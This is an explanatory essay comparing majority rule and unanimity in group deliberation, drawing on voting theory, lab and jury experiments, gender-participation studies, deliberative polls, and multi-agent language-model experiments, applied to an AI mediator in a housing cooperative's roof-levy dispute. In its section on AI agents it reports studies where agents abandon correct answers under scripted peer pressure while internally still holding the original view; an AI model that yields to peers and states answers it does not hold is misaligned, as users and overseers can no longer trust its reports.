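Step 3 fails under unanimity because a member whom the mediator advises to vote for change can block it alone. Each member must therefore want to follow the recommendation, given their own information and what the recommendation reveals. This extra condition can rule out some outcomes.

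Step 3 works partly because members who expect to have no influence may vote for something they dislike. Gerardi and Yariv describe twelve jurors with no private information, nine of whom want to acquit and three to convict. If conviction needs anywhere from two to eleven votes, all twelve voting to convict is an equilibrium, since no single juror can prevent conviction. If jurors instead refuse to cast votes that can only hurt them, the voting rule matters again, because the three who want a conviction get it only if conviction needs three votes or fewer.

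The equivalence still holds despite this objection when evidence could change every member's mind and each member's information could matter. Those conditions may be met when the question is whether the roof will last another winter. They aren't met in the vote on the full levy if E can't afford it, because no evidence would then change E's vote. Even where the equivalence holds, two groups with different rules may reach different outcomes from the same set of possible ones.

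### What people did in the laboratory

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how much of this applies to real people. They put 549 participants into groups of nine to choose between a red jar and a blue one. They varied the voting rule (simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity), the members' preferences (three profiles, from shared interests to conflicting ones), and whether members could chat before voting.

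Without chat, the voting rules produced significantly different results, in the directions theory predicts. With chat, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *The Value of Consensus*, note that participants usually shared their signals first and then agreed on how to vote. Conflicting preferences did not significantly reduce honesty, although in theory they should have.

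The experiment is good evidence that open discussion can matter more than the voting rule. It does not show that people will be equally open about a levy they cannot afford, because the participants were strangers reporting on a ball from a jar, with no reputation among neighbors to protect.

In *Why Do Committees Work?*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) investigated why people were honest. Each group had three members, whose signals were right 60 percent of the time. Members each earned 35 or 40 points if the group chose correctly, and another 15 or 10 for voting red, whatever the group decided. They told the truth more often than their payoffs justified and correctly predicted how truthful the others would be, but greatly overestimated how often their own vote would be pivotal.

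Breitmoser and Valasek attribute this mainly to overreaction. People treated their own signals as stronger evidence than they were, so telling the truth seemed more important. A standard equilibrium model with random errors explained about 40 percent of the behavior, and adding overreaction raised that to 87 percent. A dislike of lying explained much less. If they are right, people in a group are honest partly because they overestimate the strength of their evidence, and people who calculate more carefully may be less open.

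### When talking takes time

Chat was free in Goeree and Yariv's experiment. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in a paper also called *The Value of Consensus*, charged some groups to chat. They compared majority rule with two forms of unanimity. Under veto unanimity, one option is the default and a single vote keeps it. Under two-sided unanimity, which they call consensus, either option needs every vote, and the group makes no decision if the vote is split.

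In the experiment in Puca, Saral and Sepe's 2022 version of *The Value of Consensus*, groups of five had to identify a box, and each member drew one colored ball as a signal of which box it was. Each member earned 100 units for a correct choice, nothing for a wrong one and one unit for no decision. Chat was free or cost each member 20 or 60 units a minute. In theory, a group with equally good signals has no need to talk under majority rule, because the votes add up the signals correctly. Without talk, a group under two-sided unanimity would make the best choice only 17 percent of the time, because the five signals rarely all match. The average member should therefore be willing to pay up to 66 units to talk under two-sided unanimity, 17 under veto unanimity and nothing under majority rule.

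When chat was free, majority rule and two-sided unanimity did about equally well, and veto unanimity did slightly worse. When chat cost money, groups under two-sided unanimity talked the most and made the fewest wrong choices. Only one of these 640 groups skipped the chat. They were more accurate than majority groups only if cases with no decision are excluded, and their members did not necessarily earn more after paying for the chat.

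It is hard to attribute the extra talk to the voting rule alone, because Puca and colleagues also used the rule to decide when the chat began and ended. Under two-sided unanimity, any one member could start the chat, and it continued until all five wanted to stop. Under majority rule, it took three members to start it and three to end it. Under veto unanimity, all five had to ask for it, and any one could end it. Majority groups might have talked nearly as much as two-sided unanimity groups if any member could have started the chat. Much of the extra talk was also about how to vote rather than about evidence. When chat cost money, coordination took up 61 percent of it under two-sided unanimity and 22 percent under majority rule.

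*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a committee keeps gathering information until enough members agree. Rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. In *Voting as a war of attrition*, a model of committees that need consensus, members who care more are willing to hold out longer, so waiting conveys how much they care. In the cooperative, though, how long a member can wait may depend more on whether they live under the leak than on how much they care about the levy.

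Two-sided unanimity can also help when people gain from how they personally vote. A board member may want an unpopular measure to pass but also want to be on record as opposing it. Under majority rule, that person can exaggerate the case for the measure, then vote no and let the others pass it. In the 2017 experiment, Breitmoser and Valasek classified 20 to 26 percent of participants as free-riders of this kind under majority rule. Under two-sided unanimity their estimate was zero, since the measure could pass only if everyone voted for it.

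These findings support a veto in the cooperative less than they seem to. The roof stays as it is unless all five members agree. This is veto unanimity, the form of unanimity that did worst in Puca and colleagues' experiment. Leaving the roof as it is would also be better for E than the full levy, whereas nobody in the experiment had a reason to want deadlock.

### Inferences for a mediator that interviews members

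Neither the models nor the experiments included an AI mediator, so the advice that follows is inference from them and not a finding.

Private interviews can help people who are afraid of looking foolish. Fehrler and Hughes (2016) found in an experiment that greater transparency made committees worse at combining information when members cared about their reputations. But privacy doesn't stop a member from exaggerating to influence the other votes. If A exaggerates the damp to the mediator, and the mediator passes the claim on without A's name, the neighbors still hear the exaggeration but can no longer take its source into account. Separately, members may misreport their preferences to the mediator.

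The mediator should probably ask for facts before positions. It could begin with "What do you know about the roof that the others might not?", send the answers to everyone, and only then ask who supports the levy. If the answers are claims that nobody can check, such as a recollection of what the insurer said, it should not share members' preferences until it has collected the facts. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model, lying is risky under majority rule because members are uncertain about the others. Under unanimity, withholding preferences will not make members fully honest, but it may keep them from choosing which facts to share based on how they know the group is split.

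This has limits. Neighbors often know one another's views already, and some reasons, such as "I can't afford it," reveal the preference. A mediator also should not conceal a participant's direct interest. If A's cousin owns the roofing company, the others need to know that before they rely on A's account of the damage.

Mathis's result suggests that members should be open about their preferences when the evidence is documents and photographs. Once the others know that D opposes the levy, they can ask why D has described a contractor's quote but not shown it. A mediator could therefore keep members' positions private while it gathers recollections and impressions, then disclose those positions, with the members' permission, when the group turns to the documents.

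Checking evidence matters more under unanimity because a person who makes a false claim in favor of change takes little risk, since they can still vote no if the discussion goes badly. The mediator should ask for the survey behind "the roof won't last the winter", say whether it has seen the survey, and mark the claim as unconfirmed if it has not. If the bylaws impose the full levy unless all five members agree on something else, the mediator should check claims in favor of an alternative most carefully, such as "a patch would last ten years."

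Under majority rule, the mediator also has to look for what people leave out. It could ask all five members for the same things, such as photographs, quotes and letters from the insurer, so that a missing item stands out. It could also ask each member what they know that might weaken their own case. E might still withhold the photograph of the damp, but would have to evade a direct question to do so.

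A mediator could, in principle, copy the one in Gerardi and Yariv's proof by collecting everyone's information and telling them all how to vote. Members would then approve a decision without seeing the evidence for it, and some might go along only because they thought their vote could not matter. Gerardi and Yariv also show that, under any rule short of unanimity, a single round of public statements can produce the same outcomes as this kind of mediator. The mediator therefore has good reason to publish the evidence and let members draw their own conclusions.

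The mediator should also finish interviewing all five people before anyone votes, especially under majority rule. Once A, B and C agree, they have little reason to spend another evening discussing the roof, even if D or E knows something that would change their minds. The interviews take each person a few minutes, and they let the mediator share D's quote and E's memory of the failed repair with the others before the vote.

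## How the rule changes discussion in juries, mixed-gender groups and groups of AI agents

Under unanimity, A, B and C have to keep talking to D and E even after the three agree, though they may spend the extra time pressing D and E to give in instead of listening to them. The evidence on what groups do comes from mock juries, groups of men and women deciding how to share money, and, more recently, groups of AI agents.

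### Mock juries

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to mock juries of twelve. Each jury needed eight, ten or twelve votes for a verdict. Juries that needed all twelve talked the longest, and a single juror could hang them. Those that needed eight or ten usually stopped soon after they had the votes, even if the remaining jurors still disagreed.

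*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports, in its review of jury research, that jurors in that study also changed their views more under unanimity. It adds that minorities in small groups rarely persuade the majority, and that unanimity may press a minority to eventually go along. If so, most of the extra movement was probably toward the larger side. A lone juror who persuades the other eleven, as in the film *12 Angry Men*, is an exception. A minority's veto more often leads to longer discussion of its views, or to a hung jury, than to the verdict it wanted.

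A juror who finally switches to a guilty vote may have heard a good argument or may just want to go home, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

### Who speaks in mixed groups

Karpowitz and colleagues tested whether the decision rule affects who speaks. Between 2007 and 2009, they put 470 people into 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. They randomly assigned each group's decision rule and number of women, from none to five.

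Each group had to choose the "most just" way to redistribute money that its members would later earn on a task they had not yet seen (correcting spelling mistakes). A group could let everyone keep their own earnings, set a minimum income or share everything equally, and its choice applied to its members' own pay. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long everyone spoke.

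In a group of five, an equal share of the talk is 20 percent. The table gives the average share for each woman and each man.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

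A lone woman among four men took 13 percent of the talk under majority rule and 18 percent under unanimity. *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, a later SSRC summary by Karpowitz and Mendelberg, gives the majority-rule figure as about 12 percent. In groups of four women and one man, majority rule was better for the women. Each spoke about as much as the man under that rule, but under unanimity he took 29 percent of the talk.

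In the researchers' statistical model, each additional woman narrows the gap between men and women by about 4 percentage points under majority rule and widens it by about 3 under unanimity. This happens because unanimity raises the share of a lone woman or a lone man by roughly the same amount. A lone woman starts well below an equal share, so the increase brings her close to it, while a lone man starts near an equal share and ends up far above it.

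Karpowitz and colleagues think a unanimity rule leads people to assume that everyone should have a say, while majority rule makes it acceptable to leave some views out. They recommend unanimity where women are few and majority rule where women are a large majority. The random assignment supports this advice better than it supports the explanation, because they did not measure people's expectations.

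Each row of the table is based on only six to ten groups per rule, and one result doesn't fit the pattern. Under majority rule, women still spoke much less than men in groups with three women and two men. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest this could be noise, or that women need more than a bare majority to overcome the disadvantage.

After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member. No lone woman came first under majority rule. Across all the groups where men outnumbered women, a woman came first 13 percent of the time under majority rule and 25 percent under unanimity. If gender made no difference, the figure would be about 28 percent, ignoring ties. Where women outnumbered men, a woman came first 73 percent of the time under majority rule and 53 percent under unanimity, compared with an expected figure of about 70 percent. By this measure too, women came close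 to equal standing only under unanimity when men outnumbered them, and only under majority rule when they outnumbered men.

People who talked more also got more votes for influence, and the researchers estimate that talking time accounts for 59 percent of the combined effect of rule and group makeup on the influence gap. That estimate is less reliable than the comparisons between groups, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person talked.

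### Interruptions

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014) used the same recordings to study how people responded to one another. They counted an interruption when someone talked over the speaker for at least half a second. They classed it as positive if it supported the speaker (for example, "yeah, exactly") and negative if it objected or abruptly changed the subject.

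Under majority rule, more than two-thirds of men's interruptions of women were negative when women were in the minority, and over 80 percent were positive when women had their largest majority. The way people interrupted men did not change with the rule or the number of women.

These percentages seem to reflect a lack of support for outnumbered women rather than more attacks by men. Relative to how often they spoke, outnumbered women received no more negative interruptions than other women did, but they received much less support. Under majority rule, they got positive interruptions at 40 percent of the rate of the men in their groups. Lone women under majority rule encouraged others more than almost anyone else in the experiment, but they got about a quarter of the encouragement that lone women got under unanimity.

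Women whose interruptions were mostly negative rated their own influence lower, and the rest of the group also rated these women as less influential. The coding was difficult, and two independent coders agreed only moderately after correction for chance agreement.

The rule also affected which subjects came up. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert found in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* that under majority rule, women were more likely to mention children, families and people in need when the group included more women. Those groups also made decisions more generous to the poor. Unanimity partly made up for having few women. If the same happens in the cooperative, a majority-rule meeting could settle the levy without much discussion of hardship, even if E is in the room.

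### Being ignored and being pressed

These studies suggest two different harms. Under majority rule, the others can ignore a member whose vote they do not need. Under unanimity, they need every member's vote, which gives them a reason to press anyone who disagrees to give in.

There is strong evidence that majority rule leads groups to ignore women when there are few of them. The researchers randomly assigned each group a rule and measured speech directly. According to SSRC, they also found a similar pattern of participation on school boards around the country.

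The evidence is thinner for people who are in the minority only because of their opinions, as D and E are. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, people who shared their group's most common initial view spoke only about one percentage point more than those who did not. That difference could be due to chance, and it pools results from both rules. The participants were white, did not know one another and had no moderator, while members of a housing cooperative may have known one another for years.

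The evidence that unanimity leads groups to pressure people is weaker. The jury finding fits both pressure and honest persuasion. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, describes a 1994 study by Jones of a citizen task force on a controversial public housing proposal. In its first year the task force decided by consensus, and some members said afterward they were unhappy with the outcome. In its second year it required a two-thirds vote, and members felt they had more influence, but some disrupted the voting by staying away. Because the study compares two different years of a single task force, it is hard to know how much the rule caused either problem.

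Speaking time can show that a group is ignoring someone, but it is a poor measure of pressure. If four neighbors spend an evening asking E to explain the objection again, E may talk more than anyone else. A better test of pressure would compare what people say in the meeting with what they say in private afterward, under both rules.

Researchers can look inside an AI agent for a gap between what it says and the view it holds. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked language models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, 8 to 90 percent of agents switched to the peers' answer.

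Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity as they gave the new answer. In three of the four models, agents that had switched still represented the original country (Spain) clearly more often than an unrelated one. The fourth did so clearly only when the researchers hid or removed its earlier answer. Ni and Zou caution that such a trace is not a belief, and they did not compare decision rules. Still, an agent's agreement with the group is poor evidence that it has dropped the reasoning behind its first answer.

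### Voting and consensus among AI agents

Most experiments with groups of AI agents test which decision procedure produces more correct answers. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three agents discuss questions from six standard tests. The agents all ran on the same small model, Llama 3 8B, but had different expert personas. Under the consensus procedures, they revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed. Under the voting procedures, they discussed several answers and then voted.

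| Test | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA (questions that are hard to look up) | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 28.4 | 54.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, which gives partial credit. Consensus did slightly better on the three knowledge tests. Voting did much better on two of the three reasoning tests and about the same on the third. The voting averages leave out approval voting, where agents could support as many answers as they liked. They often approved all of them, and 59 percent of those discussions ended without a decision.

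These results are weak evidence on how majority rule and unanimity differ, because "consensus" included versions that needed only a majority. Kaesberg and colleagues set the required agreement at more than half, more than 66 percent or everyone. With three agents, the first two thresholds both require two agents to agree, yet their scores on the same test differed by up to 3.5 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Requiring all three agents to agree changed the score by no more than 2.3 points compared with requiring a majority. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the agents discussed and chose answers, not from how many had to agree.

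Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. Much of that difference comes from the design, which required agents to talk for three rounds before voting.

In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared similar procedures on yes-or-no questions about whether a legal statement follows from Japanese statutes. Their consensus procedure aimed for unanimity but accepted a supermajority if time ran out. With the two larger models, consensus scored higher than voting (88.5 to 84.8 percent and 88.6 to 85.2 percent). Voting scored higher with the two smaller ones (89.4 to 87.2 percent and 68.5 to 64.5 percent). Nguyen and colleagues think that weaker models agree too readily and that voting helps by keeping their reasoning separate. In another test with one of the smaller models, longer discussion before the vote lowered accuracy.

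Agreement among agents is not a reliable sign that they are right. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), when a debate stopped because all the agents agreed, their answer was correct 68 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the subject. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied three-agent groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimous agreement. The final answer matched the initial majority's on 73 to 83 percent of questions, including cases where the majority was wrong.

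A vote has a similar weakness if most voters start with bad information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which five agents voted on a language-understanding test. With one model, accuracy fell from 83 percent to 79 percent when one agent was misinformed, and to 66 percent when four were.

Agents can also change their votes too rarely to reach a verdict. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve agents the roles and evidence from the film *12 Angry Men* and required a unanimous verdict. Seventeen of 18 juries hung. GPT-4o agents changed only about one vote per discussion, even when Ersoz told them to keep an open mind, while Llama-4-Scout agents changed six under the same instruction.

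Ersoz attributes the result to GPT-4o's heavier training to follow human preferences, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that. Both models are also old by late 2026, and the agents' roles included the biases of the film's characters. Under majority rule, which Ersoz didn't test, the twelve juries that began with eleven votes for guilty would each have convicted at the first vote.

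### When the agents' interests conflict

Results on questions with right answers apply poorly to a dispute about a levy. Everyone answering a trivia question wants the correct answer, so an agent loses nothing by yielding to a better argument. If E yields on the full levy, E ends up 12 worse off, and the group has no correct answer to check its choice against.

Accuracy scores also don't measure whether a group persuaded its members or pressured them. A group that bullies its only dissenter into the correct answer scores the same as one that explains the answer well. The experiments are more relevant to factual questions within the dispute, such as whether the roof will last another winter.

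In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave three agents ten rounds to agree on how to divide a fixed supply of goods. Each agent preferred a different good. The agents achieved 80 percent of the highest possible total benefit under majority rule and 48 percent under unanimity. Benefits were more equal under unanimity, where the worst-off agent got 88 percent as much as the best-off, compared with 64 percent under majority rule.

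Unanimity was especially strict in this experiment because all three agents had to pick the same proposal as their favorite, whereas a member with an ordinary veto only has to find a proposal acceptable. Under unanimity, the groups kept the existing division in 93 percent of rounds, so some of the fairness may reflect how rarely they changed anything.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), the agents could accept or reject a single offer, which is closer to the cooperative's choice. Each of the three agents tried to get the best result for the group it represented. One agent chose the offer, all three voted on it, and each group received a known status quo payoff if it failed.

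Ali first had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which three groups had conflicting interests, with two versions of each game played under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one left some group worse off than the status quo. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Every game included a plan that would have made all three groups better off, but under unanimity the agent choosing the offer put that plan to a vote in only two of the 24 cases.

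A second experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, shows how this happens. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first agent offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second agent voted no and the others voted yes, so the offer failed under unanimity, though it would have passed under majority rule. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the second agent for the deadlock, even though it had suggested a plan that would have given every group more than a failed vote.

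The agent that stood to lose made such a request in all 60 games, but the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone in only six of them. That number rose to 31 when Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Every plan that benefited everyone passed, and the agent that stood to lose vetoed all the others.

This is a large improvement, but two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so choosing a plan at random would have done about as well. Putting the threatened agent's own request to a vote would have produced such a plan in all 60 games.

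## Deliberative polls: discussion without a group verdict

Groups ignore some members and press others partly because they must reach a decision at the end of the discussion. Participants in a deliberative poll make no group decision. They discuss a public question at length, and then each answers a questionnaire in private. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, introduced the method in the 1990s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly.

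### The procedure

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the steps of a deliberative poll and how they applied them in America in One Room, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019.

1. Organizers recruit a random sample of the population, and everyone fills in a questionnaire before seeing any material. In Dallas there were 526 registered voters, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).
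2. Participants receive a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views check it for balance.
3. Organizers assign participants at random to small groups, which averaged 13 people in Dallas. A neutral moderator leads each group.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them in front of everyone.
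5. Participants fill in the same questionnaire again, in confidence. A control group, 844 people in this case, answers both times but gets no briefing and no discussion.

In a deliberative poll, the groups agree on questions for the experts but do not give a collective answer. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists the rules for Stanford's human moderators. They may not take a show of hands, express an opinion or correct a false statement, and they do not need to bring the group to a consensus.

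Fishkin and his co-authors leave out the group verdict because they want to measure what each person thinks, free of pressure to conform. If people do agree, the questionnaires will show it. They keep the discussion because, in earlier polls that separated discussion from information, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### Do groups go to extremes?

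In *Going to Extremes*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) argues that discussion usually moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect known as group polarization. If most members mildly favor a levy before discussion, he would expect the group to favor it strongly afterward.

In *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia*, Fishkin and his colleague Robert Luskin answer that the evidence for this comes largely from juries. A jury has to decide and tries to reach consensus, its members are usually less diverse, and its discussion is less certain to be balanced. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to the balanced materials, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

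In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They counted a group as polarizing if its average opinion moved toward the nearer end of the scale. Groups did not polarize routinely or strongly, and if anything they moved slightly toward the middle. They also did not regularly move toward the views of their male, richer or better-educated members.

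This is good evidence that discussion need not polarize a group, but it can't show that the lack of a verdict is the reason. Deliberative polls also differ from juries in their briefings, moderators and mix of people. A group that had all three and also voted at the end might polarize just as little.

### What changed in the polls

Fishkin's team classed 26 of the 47 proposals in Dallas as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats chose one end of the scale, at least 15 percent of Republicans chose the other, and most members of each party leaned toward their own party's end. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 of those.

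PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, notes that participants eventually went back to their old policy views, although they remained more engaged in civic life. Enríquez and colleagues cite later work by Fishkin's team showing a lasting fall in hostility between the parties.

Stanford now runs many of its polls online without a human moderator. More than 30,000 people used its platform between 2018 and 2025. The software puts speakers in a visible queue, limits how long each can talk and privately prompts quiet members to speak. Some prompts suggest an argument from the briefing that the group has barely discussed, which the software identifies by analyzing the conversation as it happens. It asks the group to vote only on procedure, such as whether to move on, and those votes are anonymous. It never summarizes the discussion or takes a position, so it does much less than an AI mediator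 that drafts statements.

People seem to change their minds about as much on the software platform as with a human moderator. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the platform without a moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which used audio but no video, had mostly similar results.

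In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India used the platform to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to these uses if the user had to approve an action before it became final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), a summary by one of the sponsors, adds that participants in both countries wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries describe participants' final opinions without reporting how much they had changed.

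*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier polls on the platform with control groups. In a 2022 poll on virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions and shrank on the other 43. In a 2023 poll on generative AI, it grew on 4 of 44 questions and shrank on the other 40. In the control groups, disagreement shrank on almost every question. So answering a survey twice tends to bring people's answers closer together, while discussion can drive them apart.

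They also took every pair of participants and checked whether the one who favored a policy more at the start still did at the end. Their median figures imply that in 2022 about 62 percent of pairs kept their order after deliberating, compared with 65 percent in the control group. The gap appeared on nearly every question, but it was small.

A group may still influence its members even if it doesn't vote. In a 2021 American poll, Goyal and colleagues found that groups whose speakers expressed more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and so did the members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples to back up their points. Speakers may have persuaded listeners, listeners may have conformed, or the briefing may have moved both speakers and listeners.

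### When majority rule has no winner

Even if discussion often leaves people disagreeing, it might still help them decide, for instance by changing how their preferences fit together. Suppose three neighbors must choose whether to patch a shared fence, rebuild half of it or replace it all.

| Neighbor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | patch | rebuild half | replace |
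| Jon | rebuild half | replace | patch |
| Kim | replace | patch | rebuild half |

Ida and Kim prefer patching to rebuilding half. Ida and Jon prefer rebuilding half to replacing. Jon and Kim prefer replacing to patching. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a majority cycle. If the neighbors vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes, which gives power to whoever sets the agenda.

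The cycle depends on Kim, who thinks rebuilding half the fence is a waste and would rather replace it all or just patch it. Suppose Kim learns during the discussion that half a new fence would last for years, and now ranks the options replace, rebuild half, patch. If the options are lined up from cheapest to most expensive, each of the three neighbors now has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

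Jon and Kim now vote for rebuilding half over patching, and Ida and Jon vote for it over replacing, so it beats both. It is the favorite of Jon, the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favorite always wins this way when the number of voters is odd. Against a cheaper option, the median voter and everyone who wants to spend more form a majority for it, and against a more expensive option, the median voter and everyone who wants to spend less do.

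The neighbors agree that the question is how much to spend on the fence, but they still have three different favorites.

### Measuring agreement about the question

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation has this effect. They used participants' rankings of three or more options on 13 issues, drawn from nine deliberative polls. For each issue, they found the ordering of the options that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked, and recorded that share. The three neighbors would score 2/3 before Kim's change of mind and 1 after it.

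The score rose by 0.10 on average. The increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Issues | Number | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Little attention (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing in New Haven) | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | +0.116 |
| Much attention (Australian republic, British monarchy, New Haven airport) | 3 | −0.006 |

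The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of greater New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options form a natural line from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to state requirements. After the discussion, four in five people had rankings that fitted this line, but first choices were still split 23, 51, 44 and 12.

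More generally, agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so growing agreement alone does not explain why people's rankings lined up.

Participants who finished the poll knowing more about the issue showed a larger rise, 0.147 compared with 0.052 for the rest. List and colleagues take this as evidence that people were learning and not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. An experiment within the New Haven poll supports the idea that discussion contributed to the rise. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. In each half, the rise on tax sharing came largely or entirely in the period when they discussed it.

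### Objections

Nine of the 13 results concern Texas electricity, so they are less varied than 13 unrelated results would be. The score's minimum also depends on the number of options. If there are no ties, at least two thirds of people will fit some line when there are three options, and at least one third when there are four. The heavily discussed issues all had three options and so had less room to improve, although the pattern remained after a rough correction for this.

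A more serious limitation is that the polls contained no cycles for deliberation to remove. On all 13 issues, one option already beat or tied every other before anyone talked. Discussion changed which option that was on eight of the issues, but majority rule still had a winner on every one. The results show that deliberation makes preferences more orderly, which in theory makes cycles less likely.

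Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object to the ideal itself. Supporters of deliberation say that agreement about the question is easier to reach than agreement about the answer, and more respectful of different outlooks. Ottonelli and Porello argue that it is neither, because it requires everyone to judge the options by the same consideration, place them in the same order and rank them in a way that fits that order.

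One of their examples has three policies on religious schools: ban them, allow private ones, or fund them publicly. Someone who thinks the issue is how much religious education should be available will see these as points on a line, in that order. But someone who cares most about equal access might prefer public funding, then a ban, and put private schools last because only some families can afford them. This ranking makes sense, yet it doesn't fit the line. A discussion that made it fit would have persuaded the person to set equality aside.

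The objection doesn't refute the measurements, because rankings can fit a line even if people have different reasons for them. But it does mean that a higher score isn't always an improvement. The person who cares about equal access hasn't made a mistake like the one Kim corrected about how long a fence would last.

### Naming the disagreement instead of drafting a compromise

The housing cooperative's preferences are already single-peaked. In order of how much they ask members to pay, its options are no action (S), the feasibility study (R), the levy with a hardship exemption (Q) and the full levy (P). Each member likes an option less the further it is in this order from their favorite. E's favorite is R, D's is Q, and A, B and C all prefer P. The median favorite is therefore P, so P wins every majority vote. A stable winner can still be very bad for the minority, as P is for E, who ends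 up 12 worse off than if the roof were left unrepaired.

Under majority rule, a mediator that clarifies the disagreement is most useful when the group has three or more serious options and nobody can see how they relate. It could ask each member to rank all the options in private, then check whether the options can be arranged along one line that fits every ranking. With four options there are only 12 lines to try, because reversing a line doesn't change which rankings fit it. If a ranking doesn't fit, the mediator should ask the member why before assuming that they are confused. If the group is voting yes or no on a single proposal, majority preferences can't form a cycle, so this exercise doesn't make the result more stable.

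Under unanimity, the mediator can use the line to look for a proposal that does more than R and that all five would accept. E accepts R but not Q, so such a proposal might lie between R and Q, perhaps as a levy with a larger exemption. But nobody has drafted it, and knowing exactly what the five disagree about won't get the roof repaired unless someone does.

Describing the disagreement also gives the mediator influence. The neutral-sounding description "We disagree about how much to spend on the roof" leaves out E's objection, which is about who pays. A cooperative that accepted it might never discuss the exemption. In a deliberative poll, a committee whose members hold opposing views checks the briefing for this kind of slant, and the moderators add no description. An AI mediator in a small group has no such committee, so it should offer its description as a draft, include any rival description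 a member gives, and ask D and E in particular whether the draft covers their objections.

None of these polls tested a mediator that names the disagreement. Many deliberative polls have influenced later decisions by other bodies, as Luskin and colleagues note, but the small groups did not have to make those decisions. The cooperative's members have to decide about their roof. They could still follow the order of a deliberative poll by answering privately, reading the same briefing, talking without a vote and answering again. But if they expect to vote on the levy the following week, they have the same reasons as before to exaggerate the damp or hide the photograph.

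## Mediators trained to write statements the group will endorse

A mediator that drafts texts for the cooperative needs a way to tell a good draft from a bad one. In the best-known systems the standard was approval, and a model was trained on people's ratings of earlier drafts to write statements that a group's members would probably endorse.

### The 2022 model

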